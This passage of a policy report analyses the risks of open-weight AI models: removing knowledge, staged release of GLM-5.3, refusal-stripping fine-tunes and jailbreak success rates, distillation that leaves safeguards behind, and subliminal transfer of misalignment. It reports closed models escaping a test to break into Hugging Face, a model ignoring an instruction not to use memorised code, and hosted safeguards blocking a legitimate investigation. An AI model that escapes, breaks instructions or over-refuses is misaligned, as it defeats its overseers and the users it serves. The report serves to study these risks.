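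However, the attack in this study used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as the attack on *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect more training to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Other designs use the same idea. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds removable parts to a model after its main training and moves hazardous knowledge into them. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design that makes knowledge easier to remove later. After the researchers removed the Harry Potter books from such a model, it relearned them about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them, whereas fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method within ten steps.

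A separate module helps only if the dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that work on vaccines and work on more transmissible viruses share some methods and concepts, so removing knowledge of one can damage knowledge of the other.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

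A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

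This matters more as people connect models to search engines and document collections, and fine-tuning tests would miss it completely.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a person could find the information with a search engine instead. That is reasonable when one document contains a simple answer, but weaker when a novice needs help choosing among hundreds of papers, reconciling their methods or working out why an experiment failed. A model with good general reasoning could help with those tasks even if it learned none of the papers' contents in training.

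### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

Filtering training data works best when a danger depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it works for specialised biology but not for toxic language, which a model can produce without rare knowledge. They tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

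Cyberattacks require some specialised facts, such as the details of a known software flaw, but they also depend on general skills. To find a new flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what happens when a program receives unexpected input, run tests and learn from failures. Programmers use the same skills to fix ordinary bugs. A developer could remove malware and hacking guides from the training data, but removing everything that teaches these skills would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

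Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, for its advanced cyber abilities, and that they emerged from general improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning. The company ran the model on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, the most serious result on Anthropic's five-level scale. Two earlier Claude models each reached the third level once and went no higher.

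Developers may still be able to weaken cyber skills selectively. Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" them while training Claude Opus 4.7, according to ITPro, and the model was less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 is closed, so Anthropic could add software that blocks suspicious requests. The experiment doesn't show whether the reduction would survive fine-tuning by someone who had the weights.

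Roland and colleagues' removal of the cybersecurity module is also limited evidence. They trained the module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar text. The result shows that a developer can remove much of what a model learned from the cybersecurity literature, but not that the model became worse at finding flaws in code.

Biology requires general reasoning as well as knowledge, for example to plan experiments and diagnose mistakes. Casper and colleagues ask whether models could develop dangerous abilities from harmless data that passes every filter. If better models can work out more of the missing facts, a filter that is adequate today may give less protection in a later model trained on the same data.

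### The claim this evidence can support

Based on the attacks it tried, the developer of a well-filtered model could reasonably claim that restoring a particular body of knowledge would require a stated amount of specialist text and computing. This would mean that filtering makes misuse harder, but nobody has shown that it makes restoration impossible. The claim applies to harms that depend on knowledge the attacker can't easily find or supply, and it would be much weaker for cyberattacks.

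A safeguard can help even if it is only modestly expensive to remove. It may stop people who lack the patience or expertise to assemble a dataset, and it leaves an ordinary company fewer ways to restore dangerous knowledge by accident. For the most serious harms, though, the developer still has to compare K(M) with the budget of the best-equipped group likely to publish a derivative.

The benefit also depends on what other developers publish. Filtering reduces misuse most when the model would otherwise give the public a dangerous ability that no other open-weight model has.

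## Staged release and society's readiness: Inkling and GLM-5.3

A model that is good at finding security flaws does less harm if software makers have already fixed the flaws it would find. A developer that can't make its safeguards last may therefore try to give other people time to prepare. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, for example from vetted partners to a hosted service to downloadable weights. Defenders use the time between steps to strengthen their systems.

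*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a safe release depends on both the model and the "ecosystem" around it, including the people who patch software, catch attacks and build defensive tools. It recommends that the developer choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step, then use what it learns to decide on the next. A model that is too risky to publish today may become acceptable later, even if its weights haven't changed.

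The condition for publishing the weights at time t is roughly

H(M*, Dₜ) ≤ L

where M* is the most dangerous derivative that people are likely to make and spread, Dₜ is the state of society's defences, H is the expected harm and L is the most harm that anyone should accept. A ceiling claim tries to show that M* is weak, while staged release tries to improve Dₜ. But M* is still part of the condition, so a developer that waits must also find out what others could make from its model.

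Waiting helps only if defenders gain more from the delay than attackers do and somebody can tell when the defences are good enough. The developer must also be willing to cancel the last step, which is the only one it can't reverse.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines published its argument on 31 July 2026, shortly after it released the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether they would add risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It said that finding a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". Inkling handles images and sound as well as text, and people can customise it. The company therefore also considered whether it might make an existing dangerous ability much easier to use, which a comparison of test scores alone would miss.

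The company ran its own tests in three areas. The first was knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, including whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. The second was ordinary misuse, both in conversation and when the models used tools. For the third, the company paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. In all three areas, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

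Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme, sabotage work or recognise that it was in a test.

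Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to estimate their worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded from all this evidence that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This is a broader case than most developers make, and the fine-tuning study extends it to at least some derivatives. But the conclusion doesn't depend on how well prepared society was in July 2026. If a model adds almost nothing to what attackers already have, nobody needs extra time to prepare for it. The argument about readiness matters only when a model goes well beyond existing open ones, and Z.ai announced such a model two weeks later.

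### GLM-5.3 and the two-week wait

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks as a result. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 24.4%, and Kimi K3 had scored 32.2%. The closed model Claude Mythos 5 was still well ahead at 78%.

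Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. Fine-tuning alone more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score. Few organisations could match Z.ai's resources or its knowledge of the model, but anyone who had judged GLM-5.2 safe because it was poor at building exploits would have been wrong about its derivatives within two months.

Z.ai also hadn't meant to improve the model's ability to exploit flaws by so much when it rewarded the model for finding them. METR had worried about a start-up accidentally making a model more dangerous, and something similar happened at Z.ai, the upstream developer.

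During the wait, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin among those that worked with Z.ai on testing, which found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

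Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, who it said needed "an open shield". As Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. This lack of control applies to every open-weight model, but acknowledging it gives no reason to think that modified versions would be safe.

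Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had already reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

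The wait also didn't cover the whole GLM-5.3 family, since Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while holding back the main model. It released the main model's full weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement.

### What outside testers found

In its assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American models, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer gap.

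Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, followed on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders in April because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. They concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, and that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do.

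*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises Anthropic's figures. In 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview built 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On 100 tasks from an internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never did. Anthropic also had an expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day, which took less than an hour of the expert's attention. The model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

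Anthropic tested the safeguards in three ways. A misleading prompt got past them 64% of the time, and another technique did so 92% of the time. A version of the model with its refusals removed complied every time. Removing the refusals cost about $4,400 in computing on the team's first attempt and barely reduced the model's abilities. It lowered the refusal rate on three standard tests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. Other people had published similarly modified versions within days of the release.

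These simulations didn't run any code, so they show how willing GLM-5.3 was to help but not whether the attacks would have worked. Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Part of that contrast arises because Claude is closed, so an outside attacker can't edit its weights.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an independent index of general ability, close to Claude Opus 5's 63, and cost $0.68 per task compared with $2.34 for Opus 5. Restrictions on open weights would protect Anthropic from such competition. OpenAI, whose president Greg Brockman warned about models like GLM-5.3 three days after its announcement, has the same interest. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with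 that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells the processors that run these models.

Because the weights are public, others can check Anthropic's claims, and testers with less at stake broadly agree with those claims. The security company Irregular tested the released model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for any open-weight model.

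Irregular also found a reason to discount some of the high scores. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 used memorised code to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. The model might do worse on software it had never seen. The same doubt applies to other tests that use well-known open-source code, and Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too.

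### No publicly attributed attacks

On 6 October, 39 days after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert, who regularly writes in support of open models, argued that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in risk.

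How much this absence shows depends on how often investigators can tell which model an attacker used. Let N be the expected number of serious attacks with GLM-5.3 in the period, and a the share that investigators publicly trace to it by the end. If attacks happen independently, the chance that the public hears of none is

e^(−aN)

With ten expected attacks and a 5% chance of tracing each one, the chance that none would be traced is about 61%, so finding no traced attacks would be unsurprising. If investigators could trace half of the attacks, that chance would be less than 1%. Misuse of private copies is hard to trace, and many attacks take longer than 39 days to plan, carry out and discover.

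Lambert also observed that most publicly reported AI-assisted attacks involved closed models. Attackers may have used closed models more often because they are more capable. But the companies that host them can also see misuse on their own servers and publish what they find, so closed models would account for most reported attacks even if attackers used open models just as often.

The absence of attributed attacks is better evidence against the most alarming forecasts. Lambert was mainly answering people who Lambert thought had predicted that open models would cripple essential computer systems. Everyone would notice if power or payment networks failed across a country, even if nobody could name the model responsible. No such failure had happened by early October, which is evidence against an immediate collapse but weaker evidence about the following year.

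By the end of the month, developers had disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, and people had begun to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier judgement but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software, but thought it still fitted for people who already expected trouble.

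Black October doesn't settle the dispute over GLM-5.3, because defenders often find disclosed flaws first and these disclosures don't show which models people used. Even if a lack of attribution doesn't clear GLM-5.3, people should be slow to blame it for attacks that nobody has traced to it.

### Whether defenders gain enough from the wait

Defenders have some lasting advantages beyond better access to their own systems. A software maker can fix a flaw for all its users at once. An attacker needs an unfixed flaw and usually has to succeed at several further steps. In Lambert's example, someone with a working browser exploit still has to get victims to visit the page that contains it. Defenders may therefore benefit more if both sides have equally good tools.

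Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, used early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. This supports giving defenders a head start, but not necessarily publishing weights, because Anthropic kept the model closed.

Open-weight models can be useful when a hosted model's safeguards block legitimate work. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days,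 and no sensitive data left the company. Vetted access to a less restrictive closed model might have prevented the blocking, but it would not have met the need to keep the data in-house.

Once a flaw is found, however, someone still has to write a fix, test it and get it onto users' machines, and the fix itself can help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can become visible before users receive the update that contains it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks only required a victim to open a web page. Finding and fixing more flaws can therefore give attackers more material unless updates also arrive faster.

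Two weeks is very short for this work. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws that a model could exploit every 60 days. The share left after t days is

(1/2)^(t/60)

After Z.ai's 14-day delay, 85% of the flaws would remain. Only 19% would remain after 143 days, the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The 60-day figure is invented, and real software keeps acquiring new flaws. Even so, defenders got most of their time from the lag between closed and open models, and Z.ai's delay added little to it.

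The delay may still have been useful for last-minute testing and urgent repairs. It would have been most useful to people who had access to the model or whose software Z.ai's partners examined. A small company that learned about GLM-5.3 from the news couldn't do much in two weeks.

A column in Lawfare argues instead that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", so governments should prepare for everyone having a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. Better security is worthwhile whether or not that is right. But even if such models are certain to spread, delaying them still helps because it gives people more time to install updates.

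### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, three months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which gives developers a procedure for judging society's readiness. The developer weighs the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do against society's ability to withstand the harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three factors together exceed that ability. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

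| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model and for modified versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with additional measures | Restrict or stage access |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for unacceptable outcomes | Suspend or postpone release |

The framework's most valuable rule for open weights is the green zone's condition that a developer must consider versions stripped of safeguards or maliciously fine-tuned before it publishes, and can't rely on the refusals of the version it trained. The framework also calls for new tests whenever the training data, training methods, the model's tools or the form of release change significantly, so a developer couldn't simply reuse GLM-5.2's results for GLM-5.3.

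Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, writing that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't say which of their framework's zones the model was in, or give results for modified versions. Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards keeps nearly all of its ability to build exploits and refuses very few requests. If that risk is broadly acceptable, as Lambert's argument implies, the model belongs in the green zone. Otherwise, the framework would have required Z.ai to keep the weights restricted.

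The framework can't settle this, because its overall judgement includes no way to measure society's resilience. Some parts of readiness can be measured. Lee's experiment suggests counting the days between a fix becoming public and most users having it. A developer could commit to keeping the weights private until that number fell below a stated level. Without a figure like this, the claim that society is ready is hard to disprove, and a company that wants to publish the weights has an obvious reason to believe it.

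The framework's list of risks also leaves out loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open weights make this risk worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. However, the red lines they adopt from an earlier framework do include loss of control.

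Their reason is defensible. Keeping weights private doesn't prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which closed models carried out, but it meant that OpenAI could stop running them. No one can stop every copy of an open-weight model. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make some models misbehave in many other situations, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after testers had explicitly forbidden it. This evidence doesn't prove that open weights increase the danger, but it justifies testing whether they do, as Thinking Machines did when it asked Apollo Research to examine Inkling.

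### Deciding the last step on evidence

In the early stages of a release, when a model is available only through a hosted service, its developer learns what users ask for and how well the filters work. But a month without serious abuse at that stage provides little evidence about the risks of modified copies that run without the filters.

Hosted fine-tuning, one of the stages that Thinking Machines suggests, is more informative. Customers train their own versions of the model on the developer's computers, so the developer can test those versions while it can still withdraw them. The most serious attackers would probably avoid the service, but the developer would learn how ordinary training changes the model, including whether customers accidentally make it more dangerous.

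A fixed release date makes it harder to tell whether evidence affects the decision to release the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. They also found that it had failed to build a complete exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Their assessment included no tests of modified versions, and the four days left before the deadline allowed almost no time to fine-tune the model and measure the result.

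Z.ai likewise announced the length of its review in advance, and it released the weights exactly on schedule, on 28 August. It may have been ready to postpone the release if the tests had gone badly, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have. A developer could remove this doubt by stating at the start of the wait which test results, for the original model and for versions it fine-tuned itself, would lead it to keep the weights private.

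## Models distilled from closed systems

Some of a closed model's abilities can be copied without access to its weights. Anyone who can query the model can save its answers and train another model on them. If that second model is open-weight, some of the closed model's skill ends up in weights that the closed model's developer never released and can't recall.

### How answers carry skill and leave safeguards behind

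Someone distilling a model sends the teacher prompts, keeps the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to each token, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. After enough examples of debugging, it also gets better at fixing bugs that weren't in the examples.

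Answers that include the teacher model's reasoning are especially useful for distillation because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Developers of closed models usually hide the full reasoning from users. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, calls this reasoning a prime target.

A useful distillation dataset can be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation allows the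 result of one expensive query to be reused many times.

A student model doesn't automatically inherit its teacher's refusals, because they come from the teacher's weights, which the student doesn't contain. It learns to refuse from its teacher only if the training examples include refusals, and a person collecting answers about programming has no reason to seek them out. The student's developer can choose to add its own refusal training.

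The teacher's host can't monitor how people use the student either, because people who download the student never contact the host. Banning an account stops it from collecting more answers but doesn't delete the ones it has already collected.

Anthropic says it protects Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Only the safety training is in Claude's weights. An April 2026 White House memo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, warned that distillers could "deliberately strip security protocols". "Strip" is misleading because most of Claude's protections never reach a model distilled from it.

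### Distillation with and without permission

Developers of closed models may distil them more often than anyone else does. Leading laboratories routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The developer can train the smaller model on the larger model's internal activity as well as its answers, test the result and host it behind the usual filters.

Some developers allow others to distil their models. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allowed it, and the licences of many other open-weight models do too. Closed developers are more restrictive. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. Distillation isn't itself illegal, but that doesn't settle what the law requires of people who release distilled models.

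Whether the distiller had permission is a poor guide to how dangerous the student model is. A student trained on a million permitted answers about finding software flaws could be just as capable as one trained on a million answers obtained through false accounts. However, the teacher's developer can usually examine the student before release only if it did the distilling itself.

### The allegations and the evidence behind them

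OpenAI made the first prominent allegation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1. It said it had seen some evidence of distillation by groups in China, and that DeepSeek may have used its outputs "inappropriately", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). A year later, OpenAI told a US House committee in a memo that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, as The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports.

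Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
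| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |

DeepSeek, the company most often accused of distillation, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. But that share is a poor measure of how useful they were, since 150,000 exchanges is still nearly three times the number of examples Stanford used to make Alpaca.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Even so, Anthropic could ban the accounts but could not control what MiniMax released.

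In April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

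The agencies alleged in their joint advisory on distillation (2026) that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

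Some details in the advisory are questionable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and well after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence allows distillation.

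These errors don't undermine the main allegation, which several companies have made independently. But the public evidence consists mostly of conclusions. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and reports from other companies, but outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and supports limits on their access to chips. Even if every figure is correct, the number of exchanges shows how much data the accused companies collected but not how much the data improved their models.

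### How much of the gain distillation explains

At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique in AI development. According to a US official familiar with the talks, the Chinese side was open to acting where it did amount to theft but made no concrete commitments. Government documents reviewed by Reuters encourage Chinese companies to use distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't tell them to distil American models.

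People also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The three agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

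Some American experts also doubt that distillation matters as much as others claim. Uren recounts that when Kimi K3 appeared, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that its performance couldn't "be explained away by distillation". Ball's view carries some weight because it goes against OpenAI's interest in blaming distillation. Lambert thinks people overstate its effect, and that changes in training methods are making it less important.

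Asia Times reported that the White House, in its memo, said distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". But one independent index ranked Kimi K3 third among all models. Either distillation works better than the White House suggested, or Moonshot did much of the work itself.

One way to settle the matter would be to train the same student with and without the teacher's answers. The share of its improvement due to distillation would be

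share = (C_with − C_without) / (C_with − C_before)

where C_before is the score of the company's previous model. Suppose that model scored 40, the new one scores 70, and the same training without the teacher's answers would have reached 58. Distillation then explains 12 of the 30 points, or 40%. But the company might have replaced the missing answers with examples from paid experts and reached 66. Measured that way, distillation explains only 4 points, or 13%, and its main effect was to save money.

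Both sides could therefore be partly right. Only the student's developer can run this experiment on the real model, and none of the accused companies has an obvious reason to publish the result.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on traits that nobody can see in its answers. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning and found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment in detail. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted any output containing anything except numbers and separators, then trained a student on the rest. When asked its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

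Distillation can transfer misalignment and unsafe behaviour, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). Filtering the training data can't reliably prevent this, because the data may contain nothing objectionable to remove.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared the same base model, and their theory helps explain why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and a change Δ_T gives the teacher its trait. Under certain conditions, a small training step on the teacher's outputs changes the student by an amount Δ_S such that

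Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. If the two models start from unrelated weights, the same weight change can affect them quite differently, and the argument no longer applies.

Later work suggests that the effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, but can occur when they don't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

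| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of these models had only 160 million weights, and the traits were harmless preferences. The first three rows cover models from the Pythia family. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

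Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights, and that it usually disappeared when the test began with different standing instructions from those used in training. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

For a student such as Kimi K3, whose base model is unrelated to Claude, hidden transfer is probably a minor concern compared with the skills it learns from the visible content of Claude's answers. For the same reason, we should not expect such a student to pick up Claude's good behaviour through hidden transfer.

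The condition that teacher and student share a base model is easier to meet when a company distils its own models, or when people train one Qwen derivative on the outputs of another. A Qwen derivative misaligned by narrow training could write harmless-looking mathematics exercises that affect the next derivative's behaviour. Open weights also let people train a student on the probabilities a teacher gives to every possible next token, whereas people who distil a closed model against its terms often have only its answers. When Tang and colleagues trained students on these probabilities, a shared base model gave no consistent advantage.

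### What distillation does to a closed developer's safety case

A closed developer's safety case usually depends on its control over the service. If someone distills the model, most of the claims in that safety case remain true of the hosted model, but they become less informative about the total risk.

| Claim about the closed model | What distillation changes |
|---|---|
| It refuses dangerous requests | The student may not |
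| Filters and monitoring catch misuse | They don't cover the student's users |
| Only approved customers can use its strongest abilities | A customer's saved answers can teach some of those abilities to a model that anyone can download |
| The developer can withdraw it if something goes wrong | The student stays available |
| Nobody can steal the weights | Distillers don't need them |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | Its answers are unlikely to supply that ability, though a student can learn from several teachers |

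A closed model's answers can pass every filter and still teach a student model coding and scientific skills. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these skills may increase cyber and weapons risks when the student has little safety training.

If a developer wants to count this risk, the relevant quantity is

added risk = risk through the service + Σ (harm from each student − harm from that student without the answers)

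In principle, the risk calculation in the example safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues includes harm from distilled student models. But the calculation depends on how long attackers need to get past the host's safeguards, and an attacker who uses a student model doesn't have to get past them.

Current policies don't clearly assign this risk to the teacher's developer. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers argue that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A distilled student doesn't fit neatly into either category, because nobody stole the weights and the person who causes the harm may never have used Claude. "Usage" could be read broadly to include the distiller's, but the usual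 safeguards against dangerous requests would do little to stop a distiller who asks for ordinary code.

The policy states that catastrophic risk depends on the combined actions of many developers. It also requires regular risk reports on how a model's capabilities, the main threats and the company's safeguards relate to each other. Those reports would be a natural place to estimate how much Claude's answers add to the danger from other models.

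Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns contains no such estimate. It calls illicitly distilled models a significant national security risk but attributes that risk to the companies that made them. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also asks for countermeasures but does not ask developers to include distilled models in their own risk assessments.

If distillation explains most of their rivals' progress, closed developers have a stronger complaint about national security, but offering their models has also contributed a lot to the abilities of open-weight ones. A safety case that covers only the hosted service then leaves out much of the risk. Both the complaint and the omission matter less if distillation explains little of that progress.

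A safety case is supposed to estimate harm, including harm from people who break rules. Closed developers can reply that the distillers broke the rules, but that affects who deserves the blame, not how much harm results. A better reply is that each teacher model is replaceable. The agencies' list suggests that Moonshot used models from four American companies, so it could have continued without any one of them. This argument about marginal risk has a familiar weakness, which is that all four companies can make it at once.

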